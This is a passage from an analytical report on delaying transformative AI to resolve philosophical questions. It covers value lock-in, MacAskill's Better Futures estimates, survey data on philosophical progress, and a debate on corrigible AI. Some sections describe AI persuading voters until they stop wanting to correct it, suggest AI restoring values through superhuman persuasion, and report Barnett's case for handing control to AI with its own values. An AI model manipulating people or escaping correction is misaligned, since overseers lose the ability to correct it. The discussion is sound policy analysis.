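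The distribution of power could also become permanent without a single dominant group. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever claims them first could keep them indefinitely. MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond it. The distant future would belong to whoever was most powerful when the spacecraft left if star systems were allocated by "finders keepers", or to whoever was richest if they were auctioned. But castles also favored defenders until attackers found ways around them, and nobody knows whether the defenders of star systems would keep their advantage.

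### How soon the permanent decisions would come

None of these things has to happen on the day someone launches a superintelligence. People might still have years to correct its mistakes, and during that time they could use the AI while working on the philosophical questions. MacAskill gives two reasons this period could be short. AI could speed up research so much that all the necessary technologies arrive within years or decades. A government could also use a short period of control to secure a longer one. Ten secure years might let it prepare for another twenty, and those twenty for another forty.

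This works only if the government's hold on power becomes more secure as the periods lengthen. If it had a 10 per cent chance of losing power in each period, it would have only a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten periods, which would last about 10,000 years. If its chance of losing power halved with each period, from 10 to 5 to 2.5 per cent, it would have an 81 per cent chance of never losing power.

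There is little evidence that anyone would succeed in making their values permanent. The Cold Takes blogger, who had argued that this century could shape the next billions of years, names lock-in as one of that argument's weakest points in *Weak point in "most important century"*. The blogger called the original discussion "pretty hand-wavy" and could cite only informal notes by Riedel in support. *AGI and Lock-in* has since provided much of the missing technical support. MacAskill relies on history to argue that people would want to use lock-in technology. In the early thirteenth century, for example, Pope Innocent III launched a crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. It killed about 200,000 of them, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350. Cases like this are good evidence that people try to make their values permanent, but the Pope's successors did not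 keep control of Europe's beliefs.

MacAskill estimates that events this century will settle about a third of the variance in how valuable the future will be, mostly through causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover. That is a large share for one century, but he expects most of the variance to remain in 2100, when philosophers could still influence it.

### How a future could survive and still lose most of its value

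The essays in *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) compare two ways to improve the future: making a near-total loss less likely, and making the future better if humanity avoids one. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance of avoiding such a loss, and the future that follows would be 10 per cent as good as the best feasible one. Removing the risk entirely would gain 2 per cent of the best future's value. Leaving the risk unchanged but making the surviving future as good as possible would gain 72 per cent, or 36 times as much. Raising that future's quality from 10 to 12.5 per cent would gain as much as removing the risk.

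MacAskill says these numbers are close to his real views. They measure how much there is to gain but not how easily anyone could gain it, and he regards this omission as the strongest objection to his position.

The 10 per cent figure is low partly because people have so often failed to notice grave moral mistakes. Slavery and the subjugation of women seemed normal in most societies for thousands of years. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who co-wrote part of the series, describe a "common-sense utopia" that would avoid all the familiar wrongs. In it, 100 billion people live happily and almost entirely as they please, without war and with hardly any animal suffering.

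Even a future rich in friendship and art might lack most of the value that was possible. If conscious happiness is all that matters, the vast resources used for friendship and art could have supported far more bliss in minds designed for it. If friendship and knowledge matter in themselves, a civilisation that chose the blissful minds would lose nearly everything of value. This disagreement makes little practical difference today because better health or education helps on either theory, but it would become important once people could design minds to fit one theory or the other.

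MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate how one mistake could be so damaging by treating the value of the future as the product of several scores between 0 and 1. Five scores might represent how well a civilisation handles population ethics, digital minds, well-being, space and suffering. If the scores are random and independent, the average future is worth 0.03, and the best in a thousand is worth about 0.48. Only about 1.5 per cent of futures would be at least half as good as that one.

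*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that this model leaves out futures that are worse than nothing. It adds that with hundreds of such factors, the average future would be worth almost nothing compared with the best, so improving the future would be astronomically more important than survival. I think the bigger problem is the assumption that the five scores are independent. A society that reasons carefully about digital minds will probably reason carefully about population ethics too. If all five scores were always equal, the average future would be worth 0.17 instead of 0.03. The model also assumes that a low score stays low, so it describes a civilisation that has already lost the ability to correct itself.

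People might also reach the best future by deliberately aiming for it, even if it is a narrow target, just as engineers build aeroplanes although few ways of shaping metal produce one. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) argues that people are unlikely to agree on what to aim for. Their moral views may be close now only because humanity has done very little moral reflection, and could move far apart with more. Much past moral progress also came from wronged groups who campaigned for themselves. Animals such as chickens cannot do this, and companies could design digital minds that never complain.

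The main hope presented in the essay is trade between people with different values. For instance, people who want the nearest stars left untouched could give up their claims on distant galaxies to people who want to fill them with happy minds. These trades require power to be spread widely, so they would be among the first things lost if one group took control.

Before MacAskill worked through these arguments, he thought the future would achieve less than 1 per cent of its potential value if humanity survived. He then raised his estimate to nearly 10 per cent, before settling on 5 to 10 per cent. An estimate that changed at least fivefold while he wrote an essay is a weak basis for delaying transformative AI for decades, but the change does suggest that people can still learn about the question by thinking about it.

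### Whether good enough would be nearly best

MacAskill and Moorhouse call a moral view "easygoing" if it ranks a wide range of futures, including the common-sense utopia, close to the best one, and "fussy" if it ranks only a narrow range that high.

Their scale of value depends on gambles. Scoring the common-sense utopia below half of the best future means preferring a coin flip between the best future and extinction to having that utopia for certain. I suspect most people would refuse the coin flip, and MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that their conclusion is not intuitively obvious. They reach it by arguing that most ways of making an easygoing view precise turn out to be fussy:

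- **Value grows in proportion to resources.** About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one part in 20 billion of what was possible. A larger civilisation would also have to use nearly everything in almost the best way.
- **There is a limit on how valuable the whole universe can be.** The universe is probably so large that humanity can change its total value only slightly. Over such a small range, value still grows almost in proportion to resources, so the view is fussy for the same reason.
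- **There is a limit on humanity's own contribution, and good and bad things count separately.** Suppose one utopian star system takes humanity halfway to the limit. One miserable star system of the same size then does just as much damage, even if humanity has filled 10²² other systems with happy people.
- **There is a limit on humanity's contribution, and bad things are subtracted from good ones first.** This view really is easygoing. But if a million galaxies of misery exactly cancelled out the happiness elsewhere, adding one utopia around a single star would turn a future no better than extinction into a mostly great one.

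The last result is hard to accept, but it is at least as strange that the first view ranks a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, above a guaranteed common-sense utopia. The argument therefore shows that easygoing views have a serious problem, but not that fussy ones are any better. It also assumes that a moral view can compare any two futures, which MacAskill and Moorhouse call a very substantive assumption.

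In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse allowed that views on which a common-sense utopia is enough are "not totally doomed". He also warned against assuming that a future with only a tiny fraction of the best future's value would be bleak. Our own world with all its suffering removed might be such a future, and still be wonderful to live in.

Better philosophy could therefore add far more value on a fussy view than on an easygoing one. But the narrower the range of futures that count as good, the less likely thirty years of philosophy would be enough to reach one. A fussy view therefore gives a strong reason to preserve the ability to correct mistakes later, but a weaker reason to expect much from any particular delay.

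### Postponing the questions with corrigible AI

The main reply to advocates of delay is that nobody has to settle these questions before launch. Developers could build a corrigible assistant that acts on no moral theory of its own, and people could use it while they kept thinking about the questions. If this worked, the first very powerful systems would not need built-in answers to population ethics or other philosophical questions.

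In the discussion of *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, Shah was most optimistic about this approach. He hoped that most power would lie with the overseers of AI systems, not their ordinary users, and that even if users' values were corrupted, wider governance would prevent them from seriously harming everyone else.

Dai doubted that overseers could keep refusing risky requests. If cautious companies refuse, their customers can go to a company that accepts, and if all the companies agree to refuse, the technology may leak or someone else may reinvent it. Competition therefore pushes AI towards obeying whoever pays for it.

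For example, a political party might ask an AI to write the most persuasive possible message for each voter. One AI company refuses, but a rival accepts, and other parties have to follow to stay competitive. After several elections, the voters who are supposed to oversee AI hold views that AI has given them, so they no longer see any reason to correct it, even though they still can.

Shah replied that much of the danger of value corruption has little to do with AI. If a question from an AI would corrupt an overseer's values, the same question would presumably corrupt them if the overseer thought of it unaided. The AI could also help people develop a theory of value corruption, and hold back its riskier questions until the theory was ready.

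Dai saw two technical remedies. Researchers could understand philosophical reasoning well enough for an AI to tell good arguments from merely persuasive ones, or an AI could consult idealised versions of humans and use their judgment to repair people's values. Shah asked whether value corruption was an equally strong objection to these approaches. Dai thought not, because an AI of either kind could undo the damage once it became powerful enough, whereas an AI that only obeys would keep obeying people whose values had been corrupted.

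This is Dai's best argument against relying on correction, but his remedy is also alarming. He suggests that the AI might restore people's values through superhuman persuasion, which those people would find hard to distinguish from the corruption it was meant to reverse.

Shah eventually removed from his newsletter the claim that this approach would "just work", but he remained optimistic, partly because philosophical progress seems to have improved the world faster than technology has led people's values astray over the past few centuries. Shah acknowledged that this is weak evidence, because if our ancestors' values had been corrupted, we would have inherited the results and thought them normal.

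The disagreement depends largely on how quickly value corruption would become irreversible. Suppose philosophers need a century to resolve these questions. If each year after launch carries a 1 per cent chance that people permanently lose the ability or the wish to correct AI, the chance that this happens before the philosophers finish is 63 per cent. If the yearly chance is 0.1 per cent, the total is about 10 per cent.

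Delaying the launch exposes humanity to background hazard instead, estimated at 0.008 to 0.07 per cent a year in the forecasts discussed earlier. For the long-run future, then, even a corruption risk of 0.1 per cent a year would favour doing the philosophy first, provided the delay could be maintained and removed that risk. A delay would not remove all of the risk, because existing AI systems can already persuade people and would stay in use. Nobody seems to have estimated how much more dangerous a superintelligence's persuasion would be. The comparison also leaves out the people who would die during the delay.

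### Which questions can wait

A commenter who favoured corrigible AI asked Dai which philosophical problems had to be solved before launch. The questions from the start of this report, and a few that the launch raises, differ a good deal in whether they can wait.

| Question | When people need an answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How much risk justifies an earlier launch | Before launch | Choosing a launch date already assumes an answer |
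| Whom AI should obey, and what counts as manipulation | Before launch | The answer determines who can correct later mistakes |
| Decision theory | Partly before launch | AI systems may soon make binding bargains with one another |
| Metaethics | Later, if correction stays possible | People can leave it open while they keep thinking |
| Infinite value | Later, if correction stays possible | Few early decisions need to depend on it |
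| Population ethics | Before anyone creates vast numbers of minds | Minds that already exist have claims of their own |
| The moral status of digital minds | Probably soon after launch, or earlier | Companies may create such minds without waiting for an answer |
| How to divide space | Before the first claims | Early owners may be impossible to dislodge |

The questions that must be answered before transformative AI is launched are mostly about how to make decisions and who should make them. Even one AI researcher who rejects the idea that philosophy has to come before launch concedes that people may be worse off for not knowing how to weigh haste against the risk of extinction, or how to bargain well. These questions are difficult, but developers could reach a workable answer on whom their AI should obey without knowing whether moral claims are objectively true.

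Later correction offers less protection against mistakes about digital minds, which could go in either direction. If the law treats conscious software as property, companies might mistreat or delete billions of beings before anyone recognises the error. If the law gives every digital mind a vote, a population that starts at one million and doubles each year will outnumber today's humans in a little over 13 years. Humans could hardly reverse the decision after that, because they would need support from the digital majority.

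*Better Futures* recommends explicitly temporary commitments as one way to keep options open. A law on how to treat digital minds might lapse after ten years unless legislators renewed it, and a treaty might forbid permanent claims on other star systems for a few decades. This would work well for space, because unclaimed stars would still be there later. But letting a law on digital minds lapse would not bring back minds that people had deleted without keeping a copy, and it would be hard to take votes away from minds that already had them.

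Governments could instead prohibit the creation of minds that might be conscious and allow other AI. This would protect people from the mistake without delaying new medicines, as long as someone could tell which systems might be conscious. If nobody can, a cautious ban might have to cover the most capable systems, which would be much the same as delaying transformative AI.

### Barnett on entrenching present values

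Barnett uses the argument about permanence against delay, warning that delay could entrench human values worse than an AI's. He also distrusts decisions based on a slight edge, such as a 51 per cent chance that delay is better, because each new argument could reverse them. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, he considers three moral perspectives and concludes that only one, which he finds uncompelling, clearly favours a significant delay for the sake of alignment.

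There is some reason to doubt present values. Factory farming did not exist in 1900, and Forethought reports that factory farms now slaughter over 70 billion land animals a year. If that is a moral catastrophe, today's humans are not well suited to decide the values of the distant future.

One commenter on *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* argued that the values that matter are those people would endorse after careful reflection, and that other humans who reflect are fairly likely to reach similar values. The commenter also pointed out that the richest people already devote much of their wealth to what they describe as altruism, and expected that share to grow. These points give some reason to trust humans who reflect, but less reason to expect that the people in power will reflect.

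Another critic argued that waiting has value if people can learn something in the meantime and still act on it. Suppose a future under human values would be worth 50, and one under an AI's own values would be worth either 60 or 40, with equal probability. Handing control to the AI now gives an average of 50, so the two options are equally good, as Barnett says. But if researchers could first find out which kind of AI they had, they could hand over control only if its values were the better kind, and the average would rise to 55.

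Barnett answered that every action is irreversible to some extent, and that a general rule of delaying large changes would have held back the industrial revolution and much moral progress. The critic replied that the industrial revolution looks like a success in hindsight, but that this does not show caution would have been wrong at the time. Also, people in 1760 could have learned little about factories by waiting. It is less clear whether people today could learn much more about ethics or the values of AI systems by waiting. If they could not, Barnett's symmetry between delaying and proceeding would apply again.

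His argument is weakest when applied to the kind of AI that developers are most likely to sell. An AI with its own values might improve on ours, but an AI that obeys its customers would help today's people get what they already want. Launching obedient AI soon could entrench present values more firmly than waiting would, especially if it also kept today's leaders alive for centuries. During the 75 years of Dai's embryo selection plan, most people now alive would die and others with different views would replace them. Their values might be better or worse, but values could still change unless the authority enforcing the delay also suppressed new moral ideas.

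## Whether more time produces philosophical progress

Delaying AI to resolve philosophical questions helps only if people understand those questions better when the delay ends. Philosophers have argued about some of them for over two thousand years, and they disagree about how much progress they have made. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports a 2020 survey in which 42 per cent of philosophers saw a lot of progress in their field, 47 per cent a little and 4 per cent none.

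### Three senses of progress

Part of this disagreement is about what counts as progress. Progress could mean finding true answers, reaching agreement among experts, or understanding the questions better, for instance by learning which answers are possible and which arguments fail.

Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory, shows how much these can differ. A very reliable predictor offers you two boxes. The open one contains $1,000. The closed one contains $1 million if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. People who take only the closed box nearly always get $1 million. But the contents are fixed before you choose, so taking both gets you $1,000 more whatever the closed box contains.

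Philosophers have debated Newcomb's problem since 1969, and they understand it better than they did then. They know that it separates two theories of rational choice, one that treats your choice as evidence about the outcome and one that counts only what your choice causes. But they still disagree about the answer. Among those who knew the problem in 2020, 39 per cent would take both boxes, 31 per cent would take one, and the rest gave some other answer. If either choice is correct, at least 31 per cent of them already have the right answer, but nobody can show the others which choice that is.

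How much philosophical progress a delay must produce depends on what the delay is for. Developers who only want to avoid building a known fallacy into an AI may just need to understand the question better. Governments that have agreed to wait until philosophers settle a question need the philosophers to agree, because otherwise they won't know when to end the delay. The answer has to be true if an AI is going to act on it permanently.

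Agreement among philosophers is an unreliable sign of truth. Chalmers, in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, mentions the distinction between statements that are true by definition and statements that are true because of how the world is. W. V. Quine attacked it in the mid-twentieth century, and it was unpopular for decades. Chalmers suggests this was partly because Quine was powerful in the profession and influenced many graduate students. By 2020, 62.5 per cent of philosophers accepted the distinction. A government that had adopted the prevailing view while the distinction was unpopular would now disagree with most philosophers.

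### What philosophers believed in 2009 and 2020

Bourget and Chalmers ran their first survey in November 2009, when 931 philosophers from 99 departments answered 30 questions. PhilPapers, the research index that hosted it, reports 3,226 respondents in total, including graduate students and other people outside those departments. In 2020 they invited 7,685 philosophers, about 80 per cent of them in six English-speaking countries, and 1,785 completed the survey. This version had 100 questions, and each philosopher received the same 40 plus a random ten of the other 60.

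Bourget and Chalmers measured change by comparing the 2009 answers with those of 648 philosophers at 100 similar departments in 2020. They looked separately at the people who had answered both times. The table gives the percentage who accepted or leaned towards each view and none of its rivals.

| View | Departments, 2009 | Departments, 2020 | Same people, 2009 | Same people, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
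| Moral realism: some moral claims are objectively true | 56.4 | 59.9 | 54.9 | 56.4 |
| Moral anti-realism | 27.7 | 25.8 | 30.6 | 27.6 |
| Deontology: morality is mainly about duties | 25.9 | 22.5 | 22.8 | 20.8 |
| Consequentialism: only results matter | 23.6 | 21.3 | 29.4 | 23.7 |
| Virtue ethics: morality is mainly about character | 18.2 | 18.2 | 16.0 | 18.7 |
| Newcomb's problem: take both boxes | 31.4 | 31.2 | 35.0 | 33.5 |
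| Newcomb's problem: take one box | 21.3 | 20.1 | 23.1 | 21.7 |

Each of these figures moved by less than six points in eleven years. The largest changes came on questions that matter little for AI. For example, support for the view that "know" means the same thing in every context fell from 31 to 21 per cent.

Philosophers were also divided on some questions that advanced AI would make urgent. In the 2020 survey, 39 per cent thought that some future AI systems would be conscious and 27 per cent rejected this. 54 per cent thought you would die if a computer emulation replaced your brain, and 28 per cent thought you would survive. Asked what makes a life go well, 53 per cent favoured a list of several goods, 19 per cent the satisfaction of desires and 13 per cent pleasant experience alone. A civilisation choosing between friendship and engineered bliss would have to decide between these theories.

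Eleven years of ordinary academic work did very little to bring philosophers closer to agreement, and another eleven would probably do no better. If support for moral realism kept rising by 3.5 percentage points every eleven years, it would take about 95 years to reach 90 per cent.

Philosophers may still have learned something. Dellsen, Lawler and Norton, in *How Would Disagreement Undermine Progress*, distinguish making progress from being able to tell that one has made it. Someone who still rejects consequentialism after eleven years may now reject it for much better reasons, and the survey would not show the difference. Bourget and Chalmers also asked about broad, long-standing disputes, where agreement is least likely.

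Individual philosophers may change their minds more than the figures show. The shifts among people who answered both surveys were small, which Bourget and Chalmers think tends to confirm the impression that individuals never change their minds. But these shifts are net totals, so two people who swap sides leave them unchanged. Some of the change in departments' views came from younger philosophers who had not taken the first survey. Most of today's philosophers would retire during a thirty-year delay, so the profession's views could shift more than those of its individual members.

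### The case for pessimism

Chalmers accepts that philosophy makes progress, but argues that philosophers have converged on the truth about their big questions far less than scientists have about theirs. In 1900 the mathematician David Hilbert listed 23 unsolved problems. By Chalmers's count, mathematicians had since clearly solved around ten and partly solved seven. Philosophers have not reached universal agreement on any of the problems in Bertrand Russell's 1912 book *The Problems of Philosophy*.

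Chalmers writes that, on an optimistic assumption, perhaps 10 to 20 per cent more philosophers in 2009 than in 1809 held true beliefs about the big questions of 1809. At that rate, a thirty-year delay would raise the share of philosophers with true beliefs by 1.5 to 3 percentage points.

Chalmers attributes the difference to method. Experiments and proofs start from premises that nearly everyone in the field accepts and reach surprising conclusions. Philosophers who dislike a conclusion can usually reject one of the premises without giving up much. For example, critics of the total view in population ethics point out that it can favour trillions of barely happy lives over billions of excellent ones. Some of its supporters accept this and others revise the theory to avoid it, so the debate becomes more sophisticated without being settled.

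Over the past century philosophers have borrowed methods from formal logic, linguistics, neuroscience and experimental psychology. Chalmers thinks all of these produced insights but none produced agreement on the big questions. Even some results that philosophers do seem to agree on are less settled than they look. In the 2020 survey, 24 per cent of respondents accepted or leaned towards the definition of knowledge as justified true belief, although Chalmers gives the rejection of that definition as a case of large convergence.

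More researchers may not help much either. *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) observes that the profession's output has grown over the long term without philosophers converging on answers. Philosophers divide big questions into small ones, as scientists do, but are very reluctant to take one another's findings for granted. A physicist can use a colleague's measurement without repeating the experiment, but a philosopher who wants to use a colleague's conclusion about personal identity will usually reopen the argument. As a result, the answers to small questions never combine to answer the big ones.

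Dietrich (2011), in *There Is No Progress in Philosophy*, goes much further, arguing that philosophy has kept up with the times without progressing at all. He imagines Aristotle visiting a modern university, where the physics and biology lectures astonish him so much that he faints. In a metaphysics class, however, Aristotle knows exactly what the professor is talking about and raises his hand to correct some errors. The Wilson Quarterly's *Philosophy's Inertia* discusses this alongside philosopher Colin McGinn's view that the problems have solutions, but humans can no more grasp them than dogs could.

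Dietrich anticipates the reply that everyone now knows slavery is wrong. He agrees, but credits activists and political leaders for this, and says philosophers still cannot agree on why it is wrong. He admits that a few philosophers did contribute to moral progress, such as John Stuart Mill on women's rights.

If activists produce most moral progress, society's values could improve during a delay even if academic philosophy stood still. But people would still lack an explanation of why slavery is wrong, which would matter once they had to decide about digital minds. If slavery is wrong because it makes people suffer, owning intelligent software that feels nothing might be harmless, but if it is wrong because it denies rational beings control of their own lives, owning that software could be wrong too.

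### The case for optimism

Stoljar replies in *Is there Progress in Philosophy?* that philosophers have solved some of their most famous problems, and that people overlook this because new problems on the same topics replaced them.

One example is Descartes's argument that the mind is separate from the body. Descartes held that matter is nothing but extension in space, which we can understand clearly through geometry, and argued that extension could not produce thought. Later philosophers and scientists concluded that matter is something that fills space, and that what fills it is an open question. His argument therefore no longer shows that matter cannot think, even if he was right about extension.

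Stoljar's other example is David Hume's argument that it is never rational to infer that all emeralds are green from the fact that every emerald so far has been green. Hume assumed that a rational inference has to guarantee its conclusion. Most philosophers now think the evidence only has to make the conclusion sufficiently probable, so Hume's reason for scepticism fails.

In both cases, three claims conflict. The first sets a limit on what can be true or reasonable, the second says that a particular thing would exceed that limit, and the third says that the thing exists. Philosophers resolved the conflict by rejecting the limit. One complaint is that this only rules something out. Stoljar answers that resolving a contradiction always means rejecting something, and that removing a false limit opens up new possibilities.

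Philosophers have abandoned other positions too. Sense-datum theory, on which people directly perceive private mental images instead of objects, was once a leading account of perception, but only 5 per cent of respondents in the 2020 survey supported it. Other questions moved out of philosophy once researchers had reliable methods for answering them, which is how physics, psychology, linguistics and economics became separate fields. Chalmers adds formal semantics (the mathematical study of meaning) and the developing science of consciousness as recent cases.

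Chalmers doubts that these departures are the full explanation, because the new sciences often left the original question unanswered. Psychologists have learned a great deal about the mind without settling how it relates to the body. Consciousness researchers might likewise find which brain processes accompany experience in humans and still not know whether a computer program could have experiences.

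Stoljar's examples are convincing evidence that philosophers can make real discoveries, but they give less support to a delay. The argument about induction dates from the eighteenth century, and Stoljar credits twentieth-century commentators with exposing its hidden assumption, so that solution took around two hundred years. New problems on the same topic also matter more here than they do for Stoljar. A historian of ideas can count the refutation of Descartes as a success, but someone deciding whether to create a trillion digital minds still needs to know whether those minds would be conscious.

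### Whether philosophers' judgements are stable

Philosophers often test a moral theory against their judgements about particular cases. If irrelevant details sway those judgements, more years of the same work could produce more theories without bringing anyone closer to the truth. Some philosophers answer that experts have better judgement than the members of the public psychologists usually test. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* calls this reply the expertise defence.

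Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested this by showing people moral dilemmas in different orders. In one, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone switches it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In another, the only way to save the five is to push someone in front of it. Professional philosophers rated the two acts as equally bad 54 per cent of the time if they saw the switch first, and 73 per cent if they saw the push first. For those with doctorates in ethics, the figures were 50 and 75 per cent. People outside universities shifted slightly less, from 53 to 68 per cent.

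This seems to be because people's views about pushing are firmer than their views about the switch. Once they have condemned the push, many judge the switch more harshly to be consistent.

In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman looked for conditions that would remove the order effect. Their larger experiment recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They made half of the participants wait 15 seconds before answering and asked them to consider how they would respond to other versions of the case. These participants took about twice as long, but order affected them just as much. Philosophers who claimed expertise on these dilemmas were no less affected. Among professors specialising in ethics, 26 per cent rated the two acts equally if the switch came first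 and 56 per cent if it came second.

Wording had an even larger effect. Participants chose between a programme that would certainly save some people from a disaster and a gamble that might save everyone or no one. Among philosophers, 79 per cent took the gamble when the options were worded in terms of how many people would die, but only 32 per cent did when equivalent options were worded in terms of how many would be saved. The gap among non-philosophers was slightly smaller, at 83 against 43 per cent.

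Fifteen seconds of reflection is a poor proxy for thirty years of research, and the general principles that philosophers endorse may be more stable than their reactions to cases. In 2012, 62 per cent of philosophers endorsed the principle that it is worse to kill someone as a means than as a side effect if they saw the switch case first, compared with 46 per cent if they saw the push case first. In the larger experiment, the figures were 59 and 62 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

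Bourget and Chalmers also looked for order effects in their 2020 survey. They confirmed the effect for trolley cases. Among philosophers who refused to push, 33 per cent also refused to switch if they had seen the push case first, compared with about 16 per cent if they had seen it second. But they tested nine other pairs of related questions, such as personal identity and teleportation, and found no reliable effect. Judgements about trolley cases may be unusually easy to sway, so these experiments do not justify distrusting every philosophical judgement. They still suggest that experts cannot remove such biases just by thinking harder, and that anyone using their judgements should vary the order and wording of the questions and compare the results.

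### What would fill the years

These results come from philosophy as universities now practise it, and very little of that is about AI. In a forum discussion in October 2025, Dai asked why so few philosophers worked on AI alignment, and could name only one, Amanda Askell. Dai compared AI companies to a team building a particle collider with engineers but no physicists. A philosopher who had moved into AI safety full time replied that at least a few others were working on alignment at Anthropic.

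Ord estimated in the same discussion that perhaps 50 philosophers engaged with AI safety or effective altruism, and that only some of them worked on the problems Dai had listed. Even 50 would be less than 1 per cent of the 7,685 philosophers whom Bourget and Chalmers invited. Ord was then splitting his research time about equally between philosophy and the economics of training larger AI models. The economics work had more readers and its progress was easier to show, but he suspected that the philosophy was more important.

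Ord thought that AI researchers had little interest in philosophical work and probably would not use it unless its authors made a great effort to reach them. He also thought it was hard to persuade established academics to change their life's work. A pause in AI development would not by itself change either of these things, and most philosophers would go on with their present research.

A funded programme could do much more. Fifty philosophers working full time for thirty years would supply 1,500 years of work. If governments recruited a tenth of the 7,685 philosophers, they would get about 23,000 years of work over the same period. At an assumed $200,000 per philosopher per year, this would cost about $150 million a year, a small sum for governments able to enforce a worldwide pause. Recruits would also need training, since only 48 of the 1,785 philosophers in the 2020 survey named decision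 theory as a speciality and only 25 named the philosophy of computing and information.

The programme's organisers would have to be careful about whom they hired. In the 2020 survey, 78 per cent of specialists in the philosophy of religion believed in God, compared with 17 per cent of other philosophers. Bourget and Chalmers note that people's views may influence what they specialise in. A team of mostly utilitarians could quickly agree on population ethics without learning anything.

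Whether the extra work would pay off depends on why progress has been slow. Chalmers discusses several explanations and thinks all of them may be partly right. They suggest different uses for a pause:

| Why philosophers fail to agree | What might help during a pause |
|---|---|
| They use the same words in different senses | Joint work by opponents to define terms |
| The profession rewards disagreement | Jobs and grants for work that builds on others' results |
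| The questions are far from any clear data | New methods, which nobody can schedule |
| There is no objective answer | Nothing would reveal one, though people could still negotiate a compromise |
| Humans are not intelligent enough | Human enhancement, or help from AI |

Funding could fix the first two fairly soon, but they are probably not the main obstacles. Chalmers doubts that academic incentives explain why biologists could sequence the human genome while philosophers remain stuck on the mind–body problem. Derek Parfit spent decades trying to reconcile moral philosophers' views in *On What Matters*, but few of them accepted the result. The philosopher who had moved into AI safety attributed this largely to differences in basic intuitions, which argument can hardly change. The same philosopher pointed out that proofs in population ethics and decision theory show that every possible answer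 has some unwelcome implication. These proofs greatly advance our understanding, but they also mean that further work will not find an answer everyone likes.

### Waiting for more intelligent philosophers

Dai's plan for embryo selection rests on the last explanation in the table. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen has argued that answering the big questions probably takes more intelligence than humans have. He reasons that if people were well above the necessary level, they would have made more progress by now, and that it would be a strange coincidence if they were exactly at it. Chalmers replies that the coincidence would not be so strange, because humans seem to be only just intelligent enough for a vast range of questions in science and mathematics. He considers it an open question whether van Inwagen is right, and mentions enhancement as one way forward if he is.

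Enhancement would contribute little during a short delay. If parents began selecting embryos in the first year, the oldest children would be 25 in about year 26, leaving only four years of a thirty-year delay. Dai's three generations would take 75 years. The first would have almost fifty years to work on the problems, the second would have almost twenty-five, and the third would only be finishing its education when the delay ended. Most of the benefit would therefore come in the second half, long after the governments that began the delay had left office.

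A moderate increase in intelligence also might not help much. Chalmers observes that the best philosophers seem to disagree about the big questions roughly as much as other philosophers do. If greater ability brought people closer to the truth, we would expect the best philosophers to agree more. Minds well beyond the present human range might still see at once what today's philosophers miss. But the plan would then depend on selection producing people far more capable than today's best philosophers, which may take more than a few generations.

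A funded research programme and enhancement could run at the same time, and each would make the other more useful. About twenty-five years of organised research would give the first enhanced philosophers a clearer account of the possible answers and leave them fewer bad arguments to work through.

### Whether a static society would think less clearly

All of this assumes that people would reason at least as well during a delay as they do now. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* argues that they might reason worse. Tribes that misunderstand their surroundings go hungry, and armies and companies with false beliefs lose to rivals with better ones. If a world authority restricted growth, war and the settlement of space, fewer people would suffer from their mistakes. Ideas could then spread because they were enjoyable to believe, showed loyalty to a group or helped someone claim resources.

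The essay cites universities as a warning. Academics depend on their colleagues' approval for jobs and publication and may suffer little for being wrong, whereas a business that misjudges its customers loses money. Growth also lets most people become better off without taking anything from others. If it stopped, people would compete for shares of a fixed total and use moral arguments to win larger ones. The author also knows of no great intellectual advance that Japan made during the more than two centuries when it shut out most of the world.

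A commenter raised a separate worry that people might form quite different values during a long reflection, for better or worse. Many people become committed altruists because something in the world seems desperately wrong, but the worst problems would supposedly be under control during that period.

One reply is that societies have often reasoned well without rapid growth. Plato and Aristotle lived in an economy that barely grew by modern standards, and Hume and Kant did most of their work before industrialisation had changed much around them. Dietrich's example of an Aristotle who can still hold his own in a modern seminar is evidence that good philosophy does not require a modern economy. This reply only partly succeeds, because Athens was poor but also traded widely and fought constant wars. According to the essay, a long reflection would remove those pressures.

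A stronger reply is that war and commerce test beliefs about the physical world much better than they test moral beliefs. Slave-owning societies won wars and made profits for thousands of years. The essay's answer is that engineering and business teach habits of careful thought that people can apply to ethics. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's results count somewhat against this, since philosophers with years of training in logic still judged two trolley problems differently depending on which they saw first.

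How serious the danger is depends on what a delay prohibits. A pause on the largest AI systems would leave companies, laboratories and armies competing as before, so people would still suffer the consequences of most of their mistakes. A 75-year delay that restricted computing research everywhere would be closer to what the essay describes, and a long reflection under a world authority would be closer still. The author would rather have people reflect while the economy grows and humanity settles other galaxies. That would preserve the pressure to reason well, but people would make some of the most permanent decisions before they had finished thinking about them.

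## Whether AI could do the philosophy sooner

On Chalmers's optimistic assumption, thirty years of ordinary philosophy would raise the share of philosophers with true beliefs about the big questions by at most 3 percentage points. If AI could make the same progress in months, a thirty-year delay in AI would delay the answers as well as the medicines. It might then be better to build AI early and use it for philosophy before anyone takes an irreversible step.

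Clay and Ontiveros, in *Philosophers Ought to Develop, Theorize About, and Use Philosophically Relevant AI*, compare the possible effect of AI tools on philosophy to that of writing, and think philosophical progress will probably increase significantly. But a tool can help both sides of a dispute improve their arguments without settling it, and governments waiting for an answer would need AI that could find one.

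### Why AI might be good at philosophy

Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, an August 2026 essay for the research organisation Forethought, puts the chance that the world could in principle build such an AI at about 60 per cent. Bentham's Bulldog is the pen name of Matthew Adelstein, who blogs about ethics. The essay gives three reasons for optimism:

- Philosophy needs few experiments. Nobody has to build anything to work out the right answer to Newcomb's problem, so AI could make progress as fast as it can think.
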